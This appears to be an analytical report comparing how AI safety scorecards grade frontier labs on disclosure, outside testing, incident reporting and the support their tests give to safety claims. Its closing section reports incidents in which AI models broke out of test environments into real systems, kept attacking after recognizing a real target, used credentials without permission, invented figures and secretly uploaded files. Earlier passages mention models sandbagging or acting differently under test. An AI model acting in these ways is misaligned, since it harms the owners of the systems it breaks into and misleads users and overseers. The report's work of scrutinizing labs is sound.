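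The institute found no such review at any of the nine labs, so the indicator counts against all of them and can't explain why one has a better grade than another. The institute considers these reviews necessary because labs choose their own tests and decide what to disclose, which gives them an incentive to test leniently or leave out bad results.

Testing by outsiders does not fully replace disclosure by the lab. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, tested GPT-5.5 for scheming. It could do this without knowing whether OpenAI had scored its own biology tests correctly.

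### Outside testing before release

The indicator on outside testing covers whether independent experts could examine a model before its release. The institute judges their independence in four ways:

- institutional affiliation, including any ties to the lab
- freedom to choose their own methods
- freedom in how they use their access to the model
- publication freedom, or the right to publish their findings without the lab's approval

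It also considers the testers' qualifications, the depth and duration of their access, and whether the lab paid them. Four labs gave substantial information about outside testing of their flagship models, partly in system cards and partly in answers to the institute's survey.

| Lab and model | Outside testers | Access | Publication of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute | Versions from before release, with the model's full written reasoning for some tests | Testers may publish after Anthropic's review and possible redaction |
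| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, the British and American government institutes, and others | Helpful-only version without filters | Approval needed for results from before release |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Version with safety filters off | Google DeepMind publishes its own summary |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI and others | Helpful-only version without filters | Not specified |

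Z.ai told the institute it had not commissioned outside testing. The institute found no details for xAI and no public mention of such testing at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ most in how many testers they used and how much they disclosed about them. One reviewer described Anthropic as having a "minimal external footprint". The lab named only the UK AI Security Institute, which tested for cyberattacks and misaligned behavior. As a government body, the institute is unlikely to depend on Anthropic for money, but only OpenAI and Google DeepMind answered the survey question about their testers' independence.

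OpenAI stated that it had no financial ties to the American and British government institutes or to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It did not say the same of Apollo Research, SecureBio or Irregular. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but lacked the capacity to evaluate it directly. OpenAI offers all its testers payment, which some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. Google DeepMind also pays testers and says that it checks their independence. The reviewers treated payment as a limit on independence. That is reasonable, but testing is expensive, and unpaid testers need another source of funds.

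Disclosing when tests took place can also count against a lab. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time. The institute criticized this in its results because staff were using a model that no outsider had fully tested. The institute also wrote that OpenAI was the only lab to disclose how outside tests related to internal use, although its evidence sheet records that Meta's tests finished before broad internal use. The sheet gives no timing for Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so reviewers could not tell whether those labs had done better than OpenAI.

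### Who decides what outside testers publish

None of the four labs reported giving testers the right to publish findings from pre-release testing without the lab's approval. Anthropic lets testers of Claude Opus 4.7 publish independently, but only after it has reviewed and possibly redacted the text. It also wrote its own summary of the testers' main findings.

OpenAI selected five publication arrangements in the survey because its terms depend on the tester and the timing. Once a model is public, anyone can test it and publish without permission. A confidentiality agreement covers results from before release, and testers need approval to publish them. OpenAI publishes excerpts from some testers' reports in its system card and has the final say over the excerpts' content. It did not select the option under which a lab promises in advance to reproduce an independently written report without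 redactions.

Company review doesn't necessarily change what testers conclude. OpenAI cited METR, which published findings after such a review and said the review hadn't changed its conclusions or tone. Labs can have good reasons to redact, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could be dangerous. But readers can't tell whether a redaction protects the public or the lab's reputation unless someone outside the lab has seen the original.

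Google DeepMind's terms are more restrictive. The company publishes high-level summaries of outside testers' findings and decides what goes into them. A short statement that testers found no serious problem might be accurate, but readers would have to take Google DeepMind's word for it.

The indicator on bug bounties raises the same issue. These programs pay outsiders who find ways around a model's safeguards. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new method that works across many harmful requests, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that defeated GPT-5.5's biological safeguards. Both require participants to keep their findings confidential. Google's top reward is lower, at $20,000, but it lets researchers decide when to disclose a problem, provided they give notice. They can lose the reward if the disclosure puts users in immediate danger.

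### Reporting incidents and notifying governments

The indicator on serious incidents covers a lab's promises to report them, its procedures and its record. Such incidents include large-scale misuse, near misses, scheming by a model, and the discovery of capabilities with severe implications for national security. A lab can therefore have something to report before anyone is harmed, for example if a test shows that its model can carry out a major cyberattack.

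The institute looks for a clear public promise to report specific kinds of incidents to governments, with a documented procedure for deciding how serious an incident is. Labs can also earn credit for agreeing to share information with one another and for publishing reports on recent incidents.

Anthropic has published a document that explains how staff identify possible incidents, decide whether they are serious, assemble a response team and report to the authorities within legal deadlines. OpenAI said in its survey response that it had no policy and "no written requirement to notify any external body". Having no policy of its own does not release OpenAI from legal reporting duties. The institute recommends that OpenAI commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses one of its risk thresholds.

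Google DeepMind's promise is weaker than Anthropic's procedure. Google DeepMind says it aims to share relevant information with governments, where this would help safety, if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability and poses a material risk to public safety that the lab has not reduced. The lab decides whether those conditions apply. Meta also leaves itself considerable discretion, since it promises to give authorities, "as appropriate", summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

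OpenAI does better at publishing reports about people who misuse its models. The institute lists nine such reports between February 2024 and February 2026, although two have the same title and link to the same page. It lists three from Anthropic, all from 2025, and one from Google. The reports describe hacking, influence campaigns and other misuse, and OpenAI's also give the number of accounts it banned. They are useful to other labs and to governments, but they show a lab catching someone else's wrongdoing, so they are weak evidence that it would be as quick to announce that its own model had deceived testers or that someone had stolen the model's weights.

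Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Their agreement covers flaws in models, threats such as unauthorized access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. In February 2026 the Forum announced that its members had shared such information, but it didn't say which labs had done so or what kinds of incident they had reported. All four labs are part of the agreement, so it does little to distinguish between them.

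The institute's staff had no reports to list for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and entered the same description of Chinese law for all three. The law requires providers to remove unlawful content and report it to the authorities, a requirement mostly unrelated to catastrophic risk. The entries don't show whether any of the three companies has reported a dangerous capability. The institute found no information about xAI or Mistral notifying governments.

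### What the Information Sharing grade measures

Incident reporting is one of ten indicators in the Information Sharing domain, where Anthropic has a B+ and OpenAI a B-. The table shows the evidence for each.

| Indicator | Anthropic (B+) | OpenAI (B-) |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts (standing instructions to a deployed model) | Published for its own apps, but without descriptions of the tools | Not published |
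| Behavior specification | Published | Published |
| Report to the G7 on safety practices | Submitted | Submitted |
| EU code of practice | Signed | Signed |
| Safety commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit | Signed, framework published | Signed, framework published |
| The institute's survey | Answered | Answered |
| Statement against building superintelligence | Six staff signed, no leaders | Four staff signed, no leaders |
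| Serious incidents | Published procedure, three misuse reports | No written duty to notify outsiders, regular misuse reports |
| Public statements on extreme risk | Frequent and increasingly urgent | Occasional and more optimistic than before |
| Positions on regulation | Endorsed safety laws in California and Illinois | Opposed an earlier California bill, endorsed the Illinois one |

Only the indicators on serious incidents and extreme risk concern risk findings, and the second does so loosely. It covers whether a lab and its leaders publicly acknowledge that AI could cause a catastrophe, and whether they discuss this often, specifically and with evidence. The institute bases this indicator on speeches, interviews, blog posts and signed statements, and excludes system cards and technical papers.

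The heads of Anthropic and Mistral hold opposing public positions on AI risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25%. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, has said that warnings about extreme risks are often "distraction tactics". Both men were expressing beliefs about AI in general. A chief executive could regularly give warnings like Amodei's while his lab withheld an alarming result about its latest model.

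Anthropic and OpenAI have almost identical records on the G7 report, the code of practice, the summit commitments, the survey and the superintelligence statement, so the difference between their grades probably comes from the other five indicators. In explaining the results, the institute mentions that Anthropic alone publishes both system prompts and a behavior specification, and it contrasts Anthropic's support for regulation with OpenAI's record, but it doesn't mention incident reporting. Reviewers also faulted OpenAI for opposing SB 53, California's law on AI transparency, although the evidence sheet records no public stance by the company on that law.

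If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators equally and gave a lab an A on eight but an F on the two covering serious incidents and extreme risk, the average would be 3.2, which the institute would round down to a B. A lab could therefore score well in Information Sharing without telling anyone about incidents. Anthropic isn't such a lab, but readers can't tell that from its B+.

The grade supports the claim that Anthropic is relatively open about how it wants its models to behave and where it stands on regulation, but it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would publish a damaging test result. The Risk Assessment grade is more relevant to that, and Anthropic got a C+, the same as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

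### Risk information on AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman's category for sharing risk information covers only incidents, risks and capabilities, so it is narrower than the Index's Information Sharing domain. The table compares the July 2025 scores on AI Lab Watch with the Index's grades from a year later.

| Lab | Risk information sharing, AI Lab Watch | Information Sharing, AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|
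| Anthropic | 35% | B+ |
| OpenAI | 32% | B- |
| xAI | 28% | D |
| Google DeepMind | 13% | B- |
| Meta | 0% | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 0% | D- |
| Microsoft | 0% | not covered |

The two scorecards differ most on Google DeepMind and xAI. xAI has more than twice Google DeepMind's score on AI Lab Watch but is far behind it in the Index. Some of the difference could come from changes over the year, such as xAI's failure to answer the 2026 survey. Google DeepMind may also score higher in the Index because it has signed all the voluntary codes listed there, although signing them would not by itself disclose an incident or a dangerous capability.

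The category has little effect on a lab's total because its weight is 8%. If Google DeepMind had matched Anthropic's score of 35% in this category, its total would have risen by less than two percentage points. The quality of a lab's tests matters more, since risk assessment has a weight of 27%. Anthropic scored 44% in risk assessment, OpenAI 32% and Google DeepMind 29%, while no other lab scored above 1%.

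### Whether the tests support the labs' conclusions

A lab can publish detailed results and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Stein-Perlman built his companion site, AI Safety Claims, to compare what labs said about their models' dangerous capabilities with the results they gave as evidence. The site was last updated on September 1, 2025.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all published test results to show that their models were not too dangerous. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 9, 2025), Stein-Perlman argued that the labs usually didn't explain why these results indicated safety, even though the models often appeared capable, especially in biology and cybersecurity. He also argued that the labs were not drawing out their models' full abilities and disclosed too little for outsiders to tell how large the resulting error was.

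His analysis of OpenAI's o3 model in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* illustrates the argument. OpenAI had written that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. That ability would have crossed its "High" risk threshold, so OpenAI was claiming that o3 fell just short. As evidence, it gave the results of four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting.

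On the first test, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was approaching saturation, meaning it could hardly measure further improvement. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts. Stein-Perlman thought these results seemed to suggest that o3 had dangerous capabilities, and certainly didn't rule them out. OpenAI had not explained how it reached the opposite conclusion or what results would have changed its mind.

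OpenAI could defend its conclusion on the grounds that answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it, and that a novice might still fail at the bench with expert advice from a model. Google DeepMind has made a similar point about its own models, saying that written tests are a poor measure of hands-on laboratory knowledge. But OpenAI would have needed to make that argument and say what evidence of practical help would count as dangerous. Stein-Perlman objected to the missing explanation, so the objection would hold even if o3 was harmless.

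Stein-Perlman saw a different problem with Anthropic's testing of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic claimed to have shown that the model couldn't do software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Stein-Perlman thought the testers had substantially underestimated the model on at least one test and probably on more. If he was right, the model failed partly because of how it was tested, and Anthropic could not use those failures to show that it lacked the ability.

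The labs soon stopped arguing that their models were safe because they lacked dangerous biological abilities. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now said their most powerful models might give extremists substantial help in creating biological weapons. They argued instead that filters would block harmful answers and that security measures would stop extremists from stealing the models' weights. This removed the gap he had found in the o3 report, but it made the evidence for those safeguards much more important.

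System cards from 2026 show some improvement. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as having High biological capability, so it no longer has to explain why expert-level scores are reassuring. It still claims the model is below Critical, but supports that claim with numerical thresholds it set in advance for the most relevant tests. The thresholds give outsiders an idea of what would have changed OpenAI's conclusion, which they didn't have for o3.

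Other conclusions still depend on judgments that outsiders can't easily check. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave accurate and usable information, but Google DeepMind concluded that the model was below the company's threshold for biological and chemical risk because its instructions for critical stages were not novel, complete or detailed enough. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.7 could not automate the company's AI research, partly because of the trend in test scores and partly because the official in charge of its safety framework had talked to employees and observed their work. Both judgments may be right, but readers can't reproduce them from the published results.

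Tests for misalignment can also mislead because a model might behave differently when it recognizes a test. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, argues that these assessments are less reliable than labs make them appear in system cards and risk reports. Testers may also fail to draw out a model's full abilities, and a model could deliberately perform badly. Outside testing doesn't automatically solve these problems. According to the post, METR, an outside evaluator, broadly shares the labs' view that current assessments are reliable, though with more uncertainty.

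Unsupported claims also appear outside the largest labs. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* examined 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and 24 reports from HELM, a set of standard tests run at Stanford. Only 26.3% of the safety claims were well supported, compared with 38.1% of all claims. These figures come from a broad collection of models, so they don't show how often Anthropic or OpenAI makes an unsupported claim, but they suggest that safety claims deserve closer checking than other claims.

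The Index and AI Safety Claims would treat a report like the one on o3 very differently. Index staff would record OpenAI's conclusion, the four tests and the comparison with experts, all of which could earn credit. Reviewers could still mark the lab down because their grading scale mentions the validity of the tests, but the indicator mainly measures whether the lab tested systematically. The o3 report failed on AI Safety Claims because its results didn't support its conclusion.

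Checking that a report exists is quicker than judging its reasoning and leaves less room for disagreement. Staff can apply the same checklist to nine labs, and anyone with the system card can correct their mistakes. Judging the reasoning takes expertise in each field, and even two experts may disagree about what a biology score means. Stein-Perlman judged the labs' reasoning alone, and by July 2026 his site had gone about ten months without an update.

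But a lab can raise its checklist score by adding tests when it needs to explain its existing results better. If graders judge only the reasoning, they have nothing to fault in a lab that publishes nothing. Stein-Perlman aimed his June 2025 criticism at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic because they had published enough for him to find the gaps. No one could make the same criticism of DeepSeek's V4, for which the institute found no dangerous-capability tests.

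## Scoring written promises to disclose

SaferAI rates only the safety framework, so a lab's score is the same whether it releases a model with a detailed system card or with none. The disclosure scores show whether labs have committed in advance to reporting what they find.

### How SaferAI turns a policy into a percentage

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* explains the method in detail. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI published the paper in December 2025 and have revised it since. It covers the frameworks of 12 companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total: risk identification, risk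 analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Risk treatment includes how the lab will monitor its safeguards, and risk governance includes what it tells outsiders.

A lab can score 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion. A zero means the framework doesn't mention the subject, 50% means decent information with important gaps, and 100% means the highest possible standard. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

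The descriptions of the scale also refer to how complete a lab's "implementation" appears, which is confusing because the raters look only at the policy. A lab could get 100% for describing a practice it had never carried out, but Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) said that 100% meant a lab had implemented its measures in an exemplary way.

SaferAI combines the scores by taking weighted averages at each level. Anthropic, for example, scores 90% for sharing its evaluation results and 0% for promising not to interfere with outsiders' findings. These two criteria make up 85% and 15% of a group on transparency, so Anthropic gets 76.5% for the group. The group is a tenth of the monitoring section, monitoring is half of risk treatment, and risk treatment is a quarter of the total. The group therefore counts for 1.25% of the total, and Anthropic earns slightly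 less than one percentage point from it.

One researcher scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest. Two more then reviewed all the scores to check that the reasoning was sound and that the raters had treated the labs consistently. For every score, SaferAI publishes the passages it relied on, its reasoning and suggestions for improvement. Readers can therefore challenge a particular score, which they can't do with the confidential grades behind the AI Safety Index. However, all the raters were from SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates that came third.

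### The criteria that concern disclosure

Five of SaferAI's criteria deal directly with what a lab will tell outsiders. The table gives their wording, each criterion's share of the total score and the scores of five labs.

| Criterion | Share of total | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sharing of evaluation results with relevant stakeholders as appropriate" | 1.06% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
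| "Commitment to non-interference with findings" | 0.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "The company reports externally on what their risks are" | 0.42% | 75% | 75% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| "The company reports externally on what their governance structure looks like" | 0.42% | 50% | 75% | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| "The company shares information with industry peers and government bodies" | 0.42% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
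| Points earned, out of 2.5 | 2.5% | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A few scores differ between the paper's text and its appendix, and the table uses the text's figure where there is one. The largest difference is in Google DeepMind's score for sharing information with other companies and governments, which is 50% in the text and 10% in the appendix.

To get full marks for sharing evaluation results, a lab must promise to notify the authorities promptly when a model crosses a risk threshold and to publish all its assessments of dangers and safeguards. Anthropic came closest. It promised to publish summaries of its reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards when it releases the model, and to notify the American government if a model needs more than the company's basic level of protection. xAI got 25% for a list of things it "may publish", including benchmark results. Magic and Naver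 got zero.

All 12 companies got zero for non-interference, because none promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently. The Future of Life Institute also found that none of the leading labs lets pre-release testers publish freely.

On reporting risks, OpenAI got 75% for promising to publish, with each major release, the scope of its tests, the results for each danger it tracks, and its reasons for releasing the model. Google DeepMind's framework names the capabilities it tracks but doesn't commit the company to publishing system cards. NVIDIA and Naver scored lowest, with 10%.

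xAI's 75% on the same criterion looks too high. To score well, a lab is supposed to promise to tell the public which risks its models pose and what information it will provide about them. The passage that SaferAI quotes in support of xAI's score says only that advanced AI could make it easier for bad actors to develop weapons. That describes a danger of AI in general and doesn't commit xAI to reporting anything about Grok.

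The governance criterion covers who makes decisions at a lab, so it has little to do with risk findings. Microsoft scored highest, with 90%, for explaining how its framework fits into its corporate governance. Google DeepMind got 10% for referring to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them.

Anthropic and G42 both got 90% for specifying what they would share with governments and other companies. Anthropic, for instance, plans to tell AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum about worrying capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Magic got zero, and OpenAI got 10% because its framework mentions working with government and industry but doesn't specify what it would share.

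### Criteria that partly concern disclosure

Five other criteria include some element of disclosure among other requirements.

| Criterion | What the lab would disclose | Share of total | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses risk models, and "the risk models are published" | How its AI could cause harm, step by step | 4.0% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
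| "Prioritization of severe and probable risks" | How severe and likely each harm is | 0.6% | 25% | 10% | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| "The company has defined escalation procedures in case of incidents" | Information about an incident | 1.56% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| "The company has a strong speak-up culture" | Staff concerns | 0.83% | 90% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| "Strong third party verification process" for safeguards against misuse | Outside reports on those safeguards | Varies | 10% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

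A lab could get one of the best scores without promising to disclose anything. NVIDIA got 75% on incident procedures, partly for promising regular safety drills. Anthropic got 50%, though the raters noted that its framework doesn't mention sharing information with outsiders during an incident. xAI also got 50%, and promised only to notify law enforcement if "we determine it is warranted". Google DeepMind and Microsoft got zero in the appendix.

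Meta and xAI did best on risk models because their frameworks contain examples. Meta describes how someone could use AI to break into a well-protected corporate network, and xAI lists five steps in the development of a biological weapon. Microsoft got zero. Cohere led on the ranking of risks with 75% for explaining how it assesses the likelihood and severity of harm, while Magic and Naver got zero.

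Anthropic scored highest for speaking up because it promised anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and no contracts that would stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Google DeepMind and Meta got zero. OpenAI and G42 scored highest on outside checks of safeguards, at 25%, although both left themselves free to decide whether to have them. Nine of the 12 companies got zero on this criterion, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. SaferAI uses the score for outside checks only if it is higher than the combined score for the lab's own safeguards and its evidence that they work, which it was not for any of the labs.

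A lab can also earn points for promising to publish under criteria that don't mention publication. SaferAI gave Anthropic 50% on each of two criteria about whether outsiders repeat a lab's tests, largely because Anthropic had promised to release evaluation materials. Anthropic hadn't promised that anyone would repeat its tests. These scores added about 1.1 points to its total, slightly more than it earned for transparency of results.

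### What a perfect disclosure score would change

The five criteria that deal directly with disclosure make up 2.5% of the total score, the same as a single criterion on whether the board has a committee overseeing risk. Including the four partly relevant criteria with fixed weights, each at its full weight, brings the share to about 9.5%, but much of that rewards things other than disclosure.

If Google DeepMind had scored 100% on all five direct criteria, its total would have risen by about 1.6 points, from 20% to just under 22%. That might have put it slightly ahead of Meta, but still far behind OpenAI, at 33%. Anthropic was 14 points ahead of Google DeepMind overall, but only about one of those points came from the five criteria. Most of a SaferAI rating is about how a lab plans to manage risk, so the total is a poor guide even to what the lab has promised to disclose.

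### How the ratings changed

SaferAI changed its method substantially after its first ratings in October 2024. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes those ratings as grades out of five, on which no lab came close to the "strong" range above four. xAI did worst, Chow reports in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. For those first ratings, SaferAI's analysts used all the public documents they could find, including system cards and research papers. By July 2025 they were using percentages and reading only the frameworks. The 2024 grades can't be converted into the later percentages, since both the evidence and the scale changed.

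The July 2025 figures and the paper's figures are easier to compare because both use 65 criteria and Stelling and colleagues say they keep the method fixed over time. They also report that only Google DeepMind and xAI changed their frameworks during the analysis.

| Lab | July 2025 | Paper | New framework during the analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% | No |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | No |
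| Meta | 22% | 21% | No |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% | Yes |
| xAI | 18% | 16% | Yes |

Anthropic and Meta probably each dropped one point because the raters changed their minds. The paper's appendix still lists the July totals for both labs, and it gives Anthropic 75% for incident procedures, while the detailed scoring of the same policy gives 50%. A one-point difference between two labs is therefore too small to mean much.

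xAI's drop has a clearer explanation. In February 2025 its framework said that the company would notify law enforcement immediately of an imminent threat, but the August version said that it "may" do so. xAI also dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. The authors lowered several scores because of these changes, including the one for sharing information with outside bodies.

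Google DeepMind's total stayed at 20% although its new framework was vaguer in several places. The company had named three internal councils responsible for safety decisions, but now referred only to an "appropriate governance function". It also replaced a list of what it would monitor after release with a general mention of monitoring. Higher scores elsewhere may have made up for these changes, or the changes may have lowered the score too little to affect the rounded total.

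SaferAI's latest update was in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so the percentages in the paper are no longer the most recent. They also refer to the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### The peer ceiling

The median score in the paper is 18%. To find out how much better a lab could do without inventing anything new, Stelling and colleagues took the highest score any company had achieved on each criterion and combined these scores using the usual weights. The resulting "peer ceiling" is 51%.

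| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

The paper's 28% ceiling for risk analysis and evaluation appears to be wrong. That dimension has two parts, weighted 35% and 65%, and the appendix gives their ceilings as 23% and 48%, which combine to about 39%. The 28% matches OpenAI's own score, so the paper seems to have used the best single lab's result instead of combining the best scores on each criterion. With 39%, the overall ceiling would be about 54%.

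The paper suggests that labs could improve their governance by copying existing practices, but that good methods for analyzing AI risk may not exist yet. It bases this partly on the gap of only 11 points between the median and the ceiling for risk analysis. The corrected gap is about 22 points. That is still the smallest of the four, but it means labs have more to learn from each other about risk analysis than the paper suggests.

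The same calculation gives a ceiling of about 81% for the five direct disclosure criteria alone. Labs have written strong promises about most kinds of disclosure, though no single lab has made them all. The main exception is publication freedom for outside evaluators, where the ceiling is zero because no lab has promised it.

The ceiling helps rebut a lab's claim that a commitment is impractical, since another company has already made it. But making a commitment is easier than keeping it. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company outside the five that the authors consider the leaders (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). The authors acknowledge that such companies may be able to promise more because they face less pressure to follow through. For example, a company that promises to warn the government about a dangerous model will never have to do so if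 it never builds one.

### When promises and practice differ

The main objection to SaferAI's approach is that a lab can promise a lot and publish little, or the reverse. The next table compares scores for the transparency group, which covers non-interference and sharing evaluation results, with Stein-Perlman's July 2025 scores for risk information sharing on AI Lab Watch.

| Lab | Promised transparency, SaferAI | Risk information sharing, AI Lab Watch |
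|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 77% | 35% |
| OpenAI | 64% | 32% |
| Microsoft | 64% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 43% | 13% |
| xAI | 21% | 28% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead on both measures, so promises seem to be somewhat related to practice. But Microsoft promised as much as OpenAI and got zero from Stein-Perlman. This may be partly because a promise to report on powerful models has no effect until the lab releases a model the promise covers.

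xAI shows the problem most clearly. It had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a system card. In August it published a new framework that said only that it "may publish" such results. SaferAI lowered xAI's scores for the weaker wording of its commitments, but the rules gave it no way to penalize xAI for breaking the earlier promise. xAI later published test results for Grok 4.1, and those couldn't raise its score either. Its written commitments had become weaker while its reporting had improved.

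OpenAI scored only 10% for sharing information with governments and other companies because its framework didn't say what it would share. In practice, it had published a series of reports on people misusing its models by February 2026, and it belongs to the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement. The score is still informative because OpenAI can stop sharing without breaking a promise in its framework. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written duty to notify any outside body.

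SaferAI argues for rating commitments because what a lab does can differ from what it has committed to do. A system card shows what a lab did for one model, while a framework is supposed to apply to future models too. Stelling and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which in 2022 described searching its models for unknown dangers. Its later framework didn't mention this, so the raters couldn't tell whether it was a regular practice or an experiment that Anthropic had abandoned.

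They give two other reasons for leaving out system cards and papers. Counting them would favor large labs, which publish more than small ones, and system cards vary so much in detail, even within one lab, that they would be difficult to score consistently. The first reason is weaker if the goal is to measure how open a lab is. When a large lab publishes more about its models' risks, readers know more about those risks, and there is no obvious reason to ignore that.

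California's SB 53 gives written promises some additional force by allowing fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of fines could also encourage labs to promise less, because a lab that says it "may" publish its results is much harder to fine than one that says it will. SaferAI discourages this by giving vague wording a lower score, but a lab may care less about a slightly lower rating than about avoiding legal trouble.

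SaferAI's scores are weaker evidence of how much a lab has disclosed than the lab's system cards. They are more useful for identifying what the lab has committed to disclose next time, and the published quotations let readers check later whether it did. Stelling and colleagues don't do that check, but they suggest that future researchers compare labs' commitments with their practice using case studies, interviews and reports on models.

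## Findings that became public after the grades were given

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information for the AI Safety Index and can't verify what labs tell it. A lab that withheld an alarming finding would probably get the same grade as a lab that had found nothing alarming.

Information that was missing when a lab was graded sometimes comes out later, and readers can then check the grade against it. The Summer 2026 edition is well suited to this check because staff stopped collecting evidence on June 3, and several incidents became public between July and September.

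### Five cases from the summer of 2026

The grades in the table are the Information Sharing grades from the Summer 2026 edition.

| Case | When it happened | When the lab knew | When and how it became public | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: models entered the systems of three organizations during tests | From April 2026 | July 23–24 | July 30, Anthropic disclosed it | B+ |
| Google: a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a test | May 2026 | Late July | September 18, Google confirmed a press report | B- |
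| OpenAI: two models took unauthorized actions while answering questions | By May 25, 2026 | May 25 | September 16, OpenAI disclosed it | B- |
| OpenAI: agents took over a German wiki | From May 2026 | Some weeks before September 4 | September 4, outside researchers and Reuters reported it | B- |
| OpenAI: an agent entered an Australian government health portal | June 19, 2026 | By August 12 | September 23, Australia's prime minister announced it | B- |

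On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Anthropic explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that this disclosure prompted it to search its own records. Its staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained access to real systems. The models were doing exercises in which they had to find hidden information on a fictional network. A misconfiguration gave them internet access they should not have had.

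Google's case was similar. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the same outside testing firm, Irregular, had run the exercise and notified all the labs concerned in late July. Gemini stopped when it recognized that the companies were real. In Anthropic's tests, one model stopped for the same reason, but Claude Opus 4.7 kept going after recognizing that its target was real.

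### What the labs knew on June 3

Neither Anthropic nor Google knew about these incidents when the institute stopped collecting evidence, so they were not hiding them from the reviewers. The Anthropic case shows a different weakness in the grades, which is that even an honest lab can't disclose what it hasn't found. Anthropic had records of what its models had done in April, but for about three months nobody there read them closely enough to notice the problem. Anthropic concedes that it and Irregular could have caught it by reviewing the records more thoroughly.

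An outside expert who checked a lab's tests might have found it. The institute has an indicator for such independent reviews, and none of the nine labs had commissioned one. After the incidents, Anthropic said it was in talks with METR, a nonprofit evaluator, about a review that would include access to all the transcripts.

The reviewers may also have seen incomplete evidence. The institute listed only the UK AI Security Institute as an outside tester of Claude Opus 4.7, although Irregular's test environment was involved in the incident with that model. Irregular may only have supplied the environment, or the test may have been unrelated to the model's release. But Anthropic may also have used more outside help than the institute knew about. If so, the reviewer who criticized Anthropic's "minimal external footprint" was partly criticizing a gap in disclosure.

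OpenAI knew about some of its cases before the cut-off. On September 16 it published six reports of models behaving in ways it had not intended. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI discovered at least two of them on May 25, nine days before the cut-off. In one, a model used a credential without permission, failed to find the figures a user wanted, and made them up. In the other, a model put a file on the public internet without the user's knowledge so that it could cite the file as a source.

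It would be unreasonable to expect a finished report by June 3, after only nine days. But OpenAI took 114 days to publish, and anyone who looked up its B- in August was relying on a grade that didn't reflect these findings. They probably wouldn't have changed the grade by much, since incident reporting is one of ten indicators in the domain and neither case was a catastrophe.

According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, the upload for the citation seems to have happened in October 2025, about seven months before OpenAI discovered it. Much of the delay in that case was in noticing the problem, as it was at Anthropic. Another of the six cases, in which agents shared files with each other over the public internet, happened in April 2026.

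### Whether the grades predicted what labs did next

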